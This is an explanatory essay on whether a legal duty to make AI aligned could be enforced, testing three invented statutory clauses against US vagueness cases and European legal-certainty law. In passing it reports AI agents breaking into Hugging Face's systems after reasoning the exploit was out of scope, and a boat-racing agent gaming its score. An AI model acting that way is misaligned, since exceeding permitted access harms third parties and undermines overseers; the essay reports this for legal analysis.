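# Whether a legal duty to make AI systems aligned could be enforced

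## What would a duty to make AI aligned require?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if it acts as the people responsible for it intend, or in accordance with human values. The phrase "AI alignment" dates from around 2016, according to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), and was at first used in research on systems far more capable than any that then existed. Engineers now use it for ordinary chatbots as well.

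Misalignment is the tendency of a model, the program at the core of an AI system, to pursue aims or behave in ways that the people responsible for it did not intend. People did not need the term for older software, because developers wrote out its behaviour line by line. A chatbot's developer instead trains a model on a vast amount of text, and then on examples of good answers and people's ratings of its output. The model has to generalise from that material to situations nobody foresaw, and it sometimes behaves in ways the developer did not want.

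An alignment duty is any legal obligation on a developer to make an AI system aligned. Such a duty is harder to enforce than to write, and much of the difficulty comes from the word "aligned".

### Two problems inside one word

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides alignment into a normative problem, specifying how a system should act, and a technical problem, ensuring that it acts that way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes two corresponding engineering checks. Validation establishes that the developer's specification describes the right system, and verification establishes that the system meets that specification.

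A statute that required alignment would have to cover two tasks. Somebody must decide what the system should do, and the developer must then make it do that. A company can fail at just one of these. It might write good principles but train a model that drops them when a task gets difficult, or it might train a model to follow bad principles faithfully. The tasks are also partly connected. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that the training method may limit which values a developer can build in. A method that rewards a system for maximising a score suits moral theories about maximising some good, but it is less obvious how to make the system respect rights.

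### Intent or values

Gabriel also lists six things with which a developer might align a system: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. The differences matter in practice. Researchers trained a program to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. They intended it to finish the race, but it learned to circle endlessly, collecting points.

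The distinction that matters most for a legal duty is between aligning an AI system with its user's intentions and aligning it with values. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described alignment with intentions as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". Alignment with values means that the system does what is right, or at least what some community believes to be right, whatever its user wants.

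Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to pose as a bank and write a series of messages persuading his elderly neighbour to hand over her savings, and the assistant does it well. The assistant is aligned on the intent reading, if the user's intent is the one that counts, but badly misaligned on the values reading. If it refuses, the verdicts are reversed.

The assistant is in fact more likely to refuse, because developers train their models to turn down many harmful requests, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains. But then the developer's intent conflicts with the user's. If "the people responsible" are the developer's staff and not the user, an assistant that refuses is aligned with their intent, and one that obeys is misaligned. The word "aligned" doesn't specify whose intent or which values count, so both the intent reading and the values reading are incomplete until somebody does.

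Researchers have not agreed on what alignment means. Jha and colleagues treat it as a relation between what must be aligned and what it must be aligned with. One body of work seeks to align a system's observable behaviour with its developer's intentions. Another judges systems, as people use them in society, by an outside moral standard. A third seeks to ensure that much more powerful future systems have goals that would not lead them to take control from humans. Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one of these aims can set back another. Training a model to make fewer false statements serves the first two, yet some researchers in the third group may object, because a more competent system could also become better at evading oversight. This is an argument about research aims and not a measurement, but it matters for drafting a legal duty, because a developer's good-faith step towards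 compliance on one reading could be a step away from it on another. The Singapore agenda includes intended behaviour, goals and values in a single definition of alignment, but warns that other authors' definitions are not equivalent.

### Three specimen clauses

The choices are easier to see in statutory language. The three clauses below are invented, and each illustrates an approach a legislature might take. "Provider" is the European Union's AI Act's term for the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market.

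> Clause A: "A provider shall ensure that its model is aligned with human values."

> Clause B: "A provider shall take all reasonably practicable steps, having regard to the state of the art, to prevent its model from acting against the intentions of those responsible for it."

> Clause C: "A provider shall not release a model that has not passed the tests in the Annex at the stated thresholds."

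Clause A imposes an outcome duty, which a provider breaches whenever it fails to achieve the required result, however careful it was. Similarly, a haulier who guarantees delivery by Friday breaches that guarantee if the goods arrive late, even if the driver was careful and had a good excuse.

Clause B imposes a duty of effort, which the provider breaches only by failing to take the steps the law requires. A doctor likewise owes a patient competent treatment but not a cure.

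Lawyers also distinguish between rules and standards. A rule's content is fixed before anyone acts, as with a speed limit, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, case by case, as with "reasonable care". Clause C is a rule, and the other two are standards in this legal sense (unrelated to the technical standards that engineering bodies publish).

Only a provider can breach any of the three duties, so the man who wanted to swindle his neighbour would not be liable under them. The duties differ greatly in what a provider would have to do wrong.

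A provider could breach Clause A without doing anything wrong. It could hire the best people, run every known test and still be in breach because the model turned out to be misaligned with human values. The clause also does not specify how much misbehaviour counts as a breach. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that even a very small failure rate produces many failures once people use a system millions of times. If one harmful answer were enough for a breach, the provider of any popular model would probably be in breach most days. If the clause means a general tendency to misbehave, somebody has to specify how strong that tendency must be.

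A provider breaches Clause B by leaving out a precaution. "Reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law, where it requires a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. "State of the art" is the level of technical knowledge or practice against which the law measures a provider's effort, and laws differ on whether that means common practice or the best available. Breach therefore depends on the precautions the provider took, not on how much harm its model did. Clause B also has a gap, because a provider whose model deceived customers as the provider intended would not have breached it.

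The word "intentions" also creates a problem because, as Großmann warns, almost any harmful result can later pass for an unintended one if nobody fixes the relevant intention beforehand. He compares this with hindsight in negligence law, where courts judge conduct by what a person could have known at the time. Clause B would likewise need intentions fixed in advance, which in practice probably means a written record of what the model was for and what it was not to do.

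Clause C leaves less to argue about. The provider breaches it by releasing a model that failed the tests or was never tested. A provider whose model passes has complied, even if the model later behaves appallingly. The clause does not use the word "aligned", and whoever writes the Annex decides what the tests measure.

A real incident shows how the clauses differ. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, called this a misalignment incident, and Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning, which described the exploit as "outside intended scope" and concluded that the agents should continue anyway. Clause A would make OpenAI liable, whatever precautions it had taken, if a court accepted that breaking into another company's computers offends human values. Under Clause B the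 parties would argue about precautions, for instance whether OpenAI could practicably have isolated the agents better. Clause C might not apply, because it governs only release and, according to METR's August 2026 report, the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation.

American legislators have been discussing duties similar to Clauses B and C. In September 2026, senators were debating a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This resembles Clause B, but concerns harm rather than unintended behaviour. Two bills described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, early December 2026) are closer to Clause C, though neither is law. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet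 safety standards set by the government, and the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

### What enforcement needs

A legal duty needs four things before anyone can enforce it. The first is a norm clear enough for providers to know what they must do to follow it. The second is a body with the power to act, whether a regulator, a prosecutor or a court. The third is evidence that satisfies the rules on who has to prove the point (the burden of proof) and how convincingly (the standard of proof). In common-law countries, a claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The fourth is a remedy, meaning a consequence that the law attaches to a breach.

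Remedies differ in who seeks them and what they achieve. Criminal penalties follow a prosecution and can include prison. They carry the most stigma and require the highest standard of proof. For administrative fines, a regulator decides the case itself, usually with a right of appeal to a court. Some laws let a public official seek civil penalties. In Illinois, for example, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the state's new AI safety law and up to $3 million for later ones, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

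A court order governs a company's future conduct by requiring it to do something or to stop. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed a federal bill that relies on this remedy. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but could not suspend it on its own authority. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of either causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

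In a private damages claim, an injured person sues for compensation for a loss. People have already brought such claims against leading AI companies, including over chatbots' alleged role in teenagers' suicides, as the law scholar Jack Boeglin mentions in The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment*. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That is fairly close to liability for misalignment on the intent reading, though developers would be liable only if a model had acted against someone else.

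### What AI law requires so far

Binding AI laws mostly specify risks, documents and procedures, and seldom require alignment itself. California and New York enacted laws for developers of "frontier models" in 2025, and Illinois did so in July 2026. All three define these as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They all require transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028, and from 2027 it prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's framework, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A developer breaks such a law by failing to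 publish, audit or report, by departing from its own framework, or by lying, but not merely by having a misaligned model.

The California and New York laws come close to addressing alignment where, as Kolt and colleagues point out, both mention the risk that a model engages in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. These provisions cover the model's own behaviour, but they treat it as a risk for the developer to manage and don't require a guarantee that it will never happen. The EU's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent only in connection with risk, and Boeglin describes EU law on AI as mainly a set of rules of conduct for developers. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026.

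An alignment duty would be a new kind of obligation, and whether it could be enforced depends on three questions. The first is whether providers and judges could tell from the law's wording what it forbids, clearly enough to satisfy constitutional limits on vague laws. The second is where the definition of "aligned" would come from. Candidates include the legislature, existing law, technical standards bodies, regulators and developers. The third is how a regulator could prove a breach when nobody can yet inspect a model and verify directly that it is aligned.

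## Would United States courts strike the duty down as too vague?

American courts block enforcement of laws that are too unclear, which lawyers call "void for vagueness". This doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee that nobody shall lose life, liberty or property without due process of law. The guarantee binds both Congress and the states, so the doctrine would apply to an alignment duty enacted by either.

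United States courts would probably strike down Clause A, which requires a provider to ensure that its model is aligned with human values, as too vague. Clause B, which requires reasonably practicable steps, would probably survive. Clause C, the testing rule, is at little risk unless the Annex is badly drafted. These are predictions, because an alignment duty would be new and the nearest cases concern other subjects.

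### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

A court can strike down a vague law because people cannot find out what it forbids before they act, or because it leaves police officers, judges and juries to decide for themselves what the offence is, which invites arbitrary enforcement. The usual statement of both grounds comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). The Court added that people who are unsure what a law forbids say less than the Constitution entitles them to say.

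A year earlier, in *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave "in a manner annoying to persons passing by". Ohio's highest court had upheld the convictions of a student demonstrator and some pickets in a labour dispute, reasoning that everybody understands the word "annoying". The justices replied that conduct that annoys some people does not annoy others, and that the Ohio court had not explained whether the sensitivity that counted was the judge's, the arresting officer's or that of a hypothetical reasonable person. They said the ordinance specified no standard at all, not even an imprecise but comprehensible one.

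Richard Grayned lost his vagueness challenge. He had joined about 200 people demonstrating outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, and a court fined him $25 under an ordinance against wilfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. The justices found the question close but upheld the ordinance despite its imprecise wording. They relied heavily on the school setting, which let a court measure a disturbance by its effect on normal school activities. The prosecution also had to show that the noise caused the disruption and that the accused acted wilfully, and Illinois courts had interpreted similar words in a Chicago ordinance narrowly.

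In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held part of a federal statute void for vagueness. The statute gave longer prison sentences to people with three previous convictions for violent felonies, and the provision at issue counted among these any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Earlier decisions had told judges to ignore what the defendant had actually done and consider the "ordinary case" of his crime. A judge therefore had to imagine a typical attempted burglary, for example, guess how dangerous it would be, and decide whether that was dangerous enough. The Court had already tried to make sense of the provision in four earlier cases.

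The government had warned that such a ruling would endanger dozens of criminal laws with phrases like "substantial risk". Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, disagreed. He wrote that, as a general matter, the Court did not doubt that a law may apply such a qualitative standard to real-world conduct, and that people's liability often depends on judging a matter of degree correctly. Lawyers defending a duty of effort would rely on this remark, because such a duty concerns what a provider actually did.

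### How much vagueness the Constitution tolerates

The same wording may be clear enough for one kind of law and too vague for another. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), a shop challenged a village ordinance that required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The shop lost, and the U.S. Supreme Court explained why it applies the vagueness test less strictly to economic regulation. Such regulation often covers a narrower subject, and because businesses have to plan carefully, courts expect them to read the relevant law before they act. A business may also be able to ask officials what an unclear provision means. The shop could have petitioned the village for an interpretive rule instead of suing.

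Courts also accept more imprecision when the penalties are civil or when the law reaches only people who knew or intended what they were doing. They accept less when a law threatens speech or another constitutional right. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes this as a form of tiered review, in which a judge first classifies the law and then decides how closely to inspect it.

AI developers seem like good candidates for the milder test because they employ lawyers and talk to regulators constantly. But a legislature could not protect the duty from a vagueness challenge just by calling its penalties civil. In a separate opinion in *Johnson*, Justice Thomas listed vagueness rulings against laws that carried no criminal punishment. He also classed a fine for breaking a regulatory requirement as penal, even if the government collects it through a civil process. In *Sessions v. Dimaya*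 (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the reasoning of *Johnson* to a deportation law, although deportation is formally a civil matter.

### Facial and as-applied challenges

A company can challenge a law as too vague in two ways. In a facial challenge, it argues that the law is invalid for everyone, and it can do so before anyone enforces the law. In an as-applied challenge, it argues only that the law is too unclear when applied to the company's circumstances.

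Under *Hoffman Estates*, a facial challenge to a law that does not reach constitutionally protected conduct must show that the law is vague in all of its applications. A company whose own conduct the law clearly covers cannot challenge it for being vague as applied to other companies.

Suppose Clause A had been in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI had argued that the clause was too vague, the government would have replied that breaking into another company's computers is contrary to human values on any plausible account of them. Justice White made the same kind of argument in his dissent in *Coates*. He wrote that assaulting passers-by or blocking their way obviously annoys them, so the ordinance clearly covered some conduct and was not void on its face.

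The majority in *Johnson* rejected that reasoning and held that a few clear cases do not save a vague law. They cited a law against charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate" for groceries, which the Court had struck down in 1921 even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely have been unreasonable. But *Johnson* was about prison sentences, and the Court overruled two of its precedents in that case but not *Hoffman Estates*. A provider that had already done something flagrant would probably have more trouble arguing that the duty is vague than one that sued before anything had gone wrong.

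### The words that failed in *NetChoice v. Bonta*

The most useful recent precedent is about children's privacy. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2022, covers online services that children are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect. A trial judge blocked the entire Act with a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the case continues. To get one, a challenger has to show that it is likely to win.

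On 12 March 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel lifted most of the latest injunction. It continued to block, as too vague, restrictions on how businesses use children's data and a restriction on "dark patterns", which are interface designs that subvert or impair users' choices.

The main data provision barred a business from using a child's personal information in ways that it knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental to the physical health, mental health, or well-being of a child". Other provisions prohibited practices such as selling data that the service did not need, unless the business could demonstrate a compelling reason why the practice was "in the best interests of children". The dark-patterns provision also used the phrase "materially detrimental".

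California argued that "materially detrimental" has a plain meaning, and gave the examples of using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco and gambling. The judges considered these examples extreme. The Act gave no guidance on the harder cases of lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. It also referred to "a child", in the singular, so a company with millions of young users could be liable whenever one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material.

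California defended "best interests" by pointing to family law, where judges have long used the phrase to decide custody. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the phrase is clear enough there. But a family judge applies it to one child, with a detailed record of the child's circumstances. California was asking businesses to work out in advance what would be best for every child who might use a service, and at that scale businesses could not tell from the phrase what they had to do.

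Finally, the state argued that a business could break the main data provision only if it had "reason to know" of the harm. A knowledge requirement often cures vagueness, because people who know the relevant facts can see that they are breaking the law. But here the business had to know that its conduct was "materially detrimental", which it could not do without knowing what the phrase covered.

The trial judge did reject NetChoice's vagueness claim against one imprecise phrase in the Act, which required businesses to estimate the ages of child users with "a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" from their data practices. That wording is much like Clause B's, but the precedent is modest. The appeal judges lifted the injunction against the age-estimation duty because NetChoice had not gathered the evidence for its free-speech challenge, and they did not rule on whether the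 wording was clear. The Act also let businesses avoid estimating ages by giving all their users the protections meant for children, an alternative that Clause B lacks.

*NetChoice* counts against Clause A because the provisions that failed had most of the features that usually make courts lenient. They regulated businesses and carried civil penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. The main data provision and the dark-patterns provision also had a knowledge requirement. The judges quoted the Supreme Court's demand for extra rigour where speech is involved and did not explain how much it influenced them, but the trial judge considered these provisions too vague despite finding them likely to survive NetChoice's free-speech challenge.

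### A disclosure law that has survived so far

A vagueness challenge to a California AI law failed in a lower court there on 4 March 2026, eight days before the *NetChoice* decision. The law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, and lists twelve topics for it to cover. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, asked for a preliminary injunction, which Judge Jesus Bernal refused in *X.AI v. Bonta*.

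The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces long extracts from Judge Bernal's order. He conceded that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear on its own, but noted that a precise list followed it. When xAI objected that the list was not exhaustive, he answered that a law can be clear enough with no list at all. xAI also objected that the law did not define "dataset", but it had used the word throughout its own complaint and had not alleged that the term was ambiguous by industry standards.

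xAI further asked whether the law covered systems that a developer had licensed from somebody else. Because its challenge was as-applied, the judge replied, the company had to show that it actually had such systems, and it had not. He left another dispute open, over whether the law's references to "training" and "development" data mean different things, because he needed evidence about what legislators had intended and how the industry uses those words.

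The ruling only weakly supports AI regulation in general. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that Judge Bernal held only that xAI had not met the demanding test for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional. He said that later evidence might change the result.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case at the hearing on 18 November. They cited recent decisions in which the same court had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. There was still no published decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The judges' comparisons suggest that they were mostly interested in whether the state may compel companies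 to speak, so their decision may add little on vagueness.

### Applying the tests to the three clauses

Clause A has the same defect as the ordinance the Court struck down in *Coates*. People disagree about values at least as much as they disagree about what is annoying, and the clause doesn't specify whose values count or how much misbehaviour is a breach. The problem in *Johnson* was similar, because judges knew neither how to measure the risk nor how much was too much.

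A defender of Clause A could fairly point out that the judges in *Johnson* had to imagine an ordinary burglary, whereas a court applying the clause could examine facts about an actual model, which anyone with access can run. Running the model ten thousand times would show how often it gives each kind of answer, but the clause would still be unclear about which of those answers conflict with human values.

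Almost all of the reasoning in *NetChoice* seems to apply to Clause A. "Well-being" and "human values" are broad terms, and reasonable people disagree about what they cover. Like the California provisions, the clause could also make a company liable for one bad outcome among millions of users. Limiting the clause to providers that "knowingly" released a misaligned model wouldn't help much, because a provider could not know that its model was misaligned with human values until somebody had explained what the phrase meant.

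A list of examples might save the clause, as the twelve topics in AB 2013 helped California, but a list can also make a law vaguer. The provision in *Johnson* listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, followed by other risky conduct, and the judges could not work out what level of risk the four had in common. Scalia compared it to a law about "shades of red", a phrase that is clear enough alone but confusing after a list containing fire-engine red, light pink, maroon and navy blue. A legislature that defined alignment as honesty, respect for privacy, obedience to the law "and other human values" would risk the same result. Omitting the last four words would be safer, but the clause would then cover only three specific things instead of human values in general.

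An official interpretation might also save Clause A. A federal court hearing a facial challenge to a state law must consider any narrower reading that a state court or the enforcing agency has offered, as the Supreme Court noted in *Hoffman Estates*. An agency could announce, for example, that it will treat a model as misaligned only if it does one of ten listed things. In practice, providers would then follow the list and pay little attention to the statute.

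A vagueness challenge to Clause B would be much weaker because the clause concerns the provider's conduct. A court would look at the precautions the provider took and those it could have taken. Scalia said the Court did not generally doubt this sort of judgement about real events. Courts have already considered duties of this kind in data security. The hotel group Wyndham lost when it argued that it had no fair notice of what a federal regulator meant by reasonable security, but the medical laboratory LabMD later had an order thrown out because the order required reasonable security without specifying what the company should do.

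The word "reasonable" does not guarantee that a law will survive a vagueness challenge, as the 1921 grocery case shows. Clause B is more specific than that law because it states what the precautions are meant to prevent and measures them against the state of the art. A challenger would therefore argue that the state of the art is itself too unclear to serve as a standard. xAI's challenge failed partly because it offered no evidence that engineers found the word "dataset" ambiguous. A provider challenging Clause B could call researchers to testify that the field has not agreed on which methods prevent misalignment, and if they were convincing, the standard would seem much less definite. A court might still conclude that some precautions, such as isolating a model during a dangerous test, are so widely accepted that omitting them is an obvious breach.

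The weakest words in Clause B are "those responsible for it", which could mean the developer or the user, and *Coates* shows the danger of leaving that open. The legislature could easily fix this by naming the provider as the party whose intentions matter and requiring it to write them down before release.

Clause C should survive comfortably because a provider can find out before release whether its model has passed, and a regulator has little room to punish companies it dislikes. Parties would argue over details, such as whether a provider has to test a model again after a minor update, but courts regularly settle such questions without striking laws down. The Annex poses the main risk. If one of its tests were whether an examiner considers the model's character good, compliance would depend on the examiner's taste, much as compliance in Cincinnati depended on whether a police officer felt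 annoyed.

### Does a duty about values regulate speech?

A chatbot's output is mostly language, and courts are stricter about vagueness when a law affects speech. It therefore matters whether an alignment duty is a law about speech or about product safety.

There is a good argument that Clause A regulates speech. A law is "content based", and so subject to the most demanding constitutional review, if it applies to speech because of the speech's topic or message. A law that looks neutral can also be content based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people say. In 2024, in an earlier round of the NetChoice litigation, the Ninth Circuit held that California regulated speech when it required companies to assess and reduce the risk of showing children harmful material, because companies could not do so without considering content. A provider could hardly align a chatbot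 with human values without considering content either, because it would have to decide how the chatbot should discuss abortion, religion or war.

Judge Bernal's order in *X.AI v. Bonta* supports the same conclusion. xAI had claimed that the disclosure law was an indirect attempt to influence the viewpoints its models express. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, he rejected this because nothing in the law suggested that California was trying to influence the models' outputs or planned to censor them. Clause A would be an open attempt to influence outputs, so a state could not defend it that way.

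The vagueness would also cause more harm if the duty covered speech. A provider that did not know which answers a regulator might consider misaligned would have an incentive to make its chatbot refuse any controversial question. The justices in *Grayned* were worried about this kind of over-caution.

But much of what people mean by misalignment is not speech in any ordinary sense. An AI agent that deletes files, moves money or enters a computer system without permission is acting, even though it acts by producing text. In free-speech cases, the Ninth Circuit first asks whether a law is aimed at conduct with a significant expressive element or inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. A duty to prevent break-ins would do neither. In *Hoffman Estates*, the village could consider drug-related literature displayed near a pipe when deciding whether the shop needed a licence to sell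 the pipe, because the ordinance regulated the sale of the pipe, not the literature. Governments could similarly argue that a model's text is simply how a dangerous product operates.

Both arguments are right about some applications of the duty, and its wording determines which applications matter most. Courts would probably apply the stricter test to Clause A, because a regulator could not apply the clause to a chatbot without choosing between messages. Clause A would probably fail the milder test too, so the outcome depends less on the argument about speech. Clause B lets the provider choose the values. A company could record that it intends its chatbot to discuss abortion frankly, and would then have no reason to silence the chatbot for fear of the regulator. Under Clause C, a test of whether a model helps people break into power stations is easy to present as product safety, but a test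 of whether its political answers are balanced is plainly about speech.

A company challenging an alignment duty would still have reason to argue vagueness first. To get a whole law struck down on free-speech grounds, it would have to set out the law's full range of applications and show that the number of unconstitutional ones is substantial compared with the legitimate ones. NetChoice failed to do this for the age-estimation duty. Its vagueness challenge needed far less evidence, because the Ninth Circuit could see from the Act's wording that businesses would not know what to do.

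## Would the duty meet European requirements of legal certainty?

European courts also object to unclear laws. Under the principle of legal certainty, people must be able to tell from a law what it requires of them and what penalty they risk. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the principle when it decides whether a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Justice in Luxembourg applies it to EU law, which it can declare invalid.

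Clauses B and C would probably satisfy both courts. Clause A might remain law, but a regulator would struggle to fine anyone under it. These are again predictions, because the nearest cases are about newspapers, vitamins and oil spills. *Article 7*, the European Court of Human Rights' running list of notable cases on the Convention's ban on punishment without law, has entries up to 29 October 2026 and describes none as concerning AI.

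### What people must be able to foresee

In 1972 *The Sunday Times* planned an article about thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, while families were suing Distillers, the company that had sold it in Britain. English judges banned the article as a contempt of court, an offence that earlier judges had developed without a statute. The publisher complained that the offence was vague and that Britain's highest court had relied on a new principle against publishing material that prejudged a pending case.

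In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that a law must be accessible, and precise enough for people to foresee, with professional advice if necessary, the consequences of their conduct "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances". The court did not require certainty, because that would make the law too rigid to keep up with events. It had some doubts about how precisely English judges had stated the principle, but thought the publisher could have foreseen the risk. The editor had sworn that a lawyer warned him that this article, unlike earlier ones, included evidence about Distillers' liability. The newspaper still won, because the court found the ban unnecessary. An AI company whose own staff had warned that a model might count as misaligned would also find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk.

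The same test applies to criminal convictions, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Cantoni v. France* (1996) shows. Michel Cantoni, a supermarket manager, was fined 10,000 francs for selling products such as vitamin C and surgical alcohol, which only pharmacists could sell if they were "medicinal products". French law defined these to include any substance "presented for treating or preventing disease". Appeal courts had disagreed about whether the same types of product were medicinal. The Douai court ruled in April 1987 that vitamin C was, and in February 1988 that it was not.

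The judges ruled unanimously against Cantoni. They said that general categories often have grey areas at their edges, which are acceptable if the definition is clear in the large majority of cases. They also expected people in business to take special care in assessing the risks of their work, and thought a lawyer could have told Cantoni that he risked prosecution. But the decisive point for them was that, since 1957 at the latest, France's Court of Cassation had never accepted that a product of this type fell outside the definition. Cantoni's lawyer could have looked up three decades of consistent rulings, but there would be none on a new alignment duty.

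### When a fine counts as punishment

The requirement of legal certainty is stricter where a law imposes penalties. Article 7 of the Convention and Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbid punishment for conduct that was not an offence at the time. Under Article 7, the law must also define the offence and its penalty clearly, and judges may not extend an offence by analogy if this disadvantages the accused. The EU is not a party to the Convention, but Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning, so the case law of the European Court of Human Rights is also relevant to EU fines.

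A state cannot avoid these guarantees by calling a fine administrative. Since *Engel v. Netherlands*, a 1976 case about military discipline, the Strasbourg court has decided whether a charge is criminal by considering how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and the nature and severity of the penalty. The national classification carries little weight, and either of the other two can be enough alone.

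The leading example for companies is *A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011). Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini €6 million over a cartel in diabetes tests. Nobody could go to prison over the fine, and Italian law did not treat the cartel as a crime. The European Court of Human Rights still classed the fine as criminal, because competition rules protect the general interests of society and because the fine was large and meant to punish and deter.

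*Menarini* concerned the right to a fair trial in Article 6, but the European Court of Human Rights explains in its guide to Article 7 that "penalty" must have the same meaning throughout the Convention. In 2020 it applied Article 7 to administrative fines for market manipulation in Greece. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2023, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. Italy had fined two Volkswagen companies €5 million over diesel cars with systems that distorted emissions measurements, and the court held that such a fine is criminal in nature if it is severe and has a punitive purpose. Fines under the AI Act, which can reach a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover, would very probably qualify as criminal.

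An order to withdraw a dangerous model would probably not count as a penalty, because its purpose is to prevent harm. The European Court of Human Rights has held, for instance, that revoking a liquidator's licence was not a penalty.

Article 7 creates another problem for Clause A besides vagueness. According to the same European Court of Human Rights guide, a state can in principle impose a penalty only if there is a mental link between the offender and the offence, meaning some degree of personal fault. States may still presume liability within limits. A provider can breach Clause A without fault, so a fine could violate Article 7 even if everyone agreed on what human values were.

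### Open terms in penal laws

Legislatures can still use open terms in penal laws. In 2005 the EU adopted a directive that required member states to punish polluting discharges from ships caused by "serious negligence", a term it did not define. Shipping organisations argued that this violated legal certainty. The European Court of Justice rejected the argument in *Intertanko* (2008). It reasoned that a legislature cannot foresee every situation to which such a test will apply, and that all the member states' legal systems already used the concept of negligence. National laws would also have to implement the directive and define the actual offences. The court then defined serious negligence as a patent breach of a duty of care that the person could have met, given his knowledge, abilities and situation.

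German constitutional law reaches a similar result. Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows punishment only if a statute made the act punishable beforehand, and this covers regulatory fines as well as crimes. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the notoriously broad offence of breach of trust, which punishes people who violate a duty to look after someone else's assets and so cause a loss. The judges accepted the open wording but told the criminal courts to make it more precise through their rulings. They also overturned one of the convictions before them because the lower courts had not properly established that there was a loss.

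France provides a counterexample in a 2017 law that requires large companies to draw up and carry out a plan with reasonable measures to prevent serious violations of human rights, harm to people's health and safety, and environmental damage, including by their suppliers. Fines for breaching this duty could have exceeded €10 million. Before the law took effect, the Constitutional Council struck out the fines but left the duty's requirements untouched, according to the French Foreign Ministry. Simmons & Simmons' *Publication of the law regarding duty of care for parent and other companies* attributes the decision to imprecise drafting of both the obligations and the range of companies they covered. Courts could still order a company to comply or pay damages, so a duty can be too vague to support a fine and still have some legal force.

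### How the three clauses would fare

Most of the reasons the shipping directive was upheld don't apply to Clause A. The judges in *Intertanko* could draw on a concept of negligence that every member state already used, but no country has a settled legal meaning for "aligned with human values". If the clause were in an EU regulation, which applies directly, there would be no national implementing law to define the offence either. The French decision is an even closer precedent, because the Council criticised the law's broad reference to human rights, even though human rights, unlike "human values", are set out in treaties and have been interpreted in decades of case law.

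A regulator might cite *Cantoni* and reply that the clause is clear in the large majority of cases. Anyone would agree that almost everything a chatbot writes, such as recipes and computer code, is consistent with human values. But the clause requires the model to be aligned, not each answer, so it has to be clear which models comply. All models sometimes misbehave, and the clause doesn't set a threshold for how much misbehaviour is allowed, so it is unclear whether almost every model complies.

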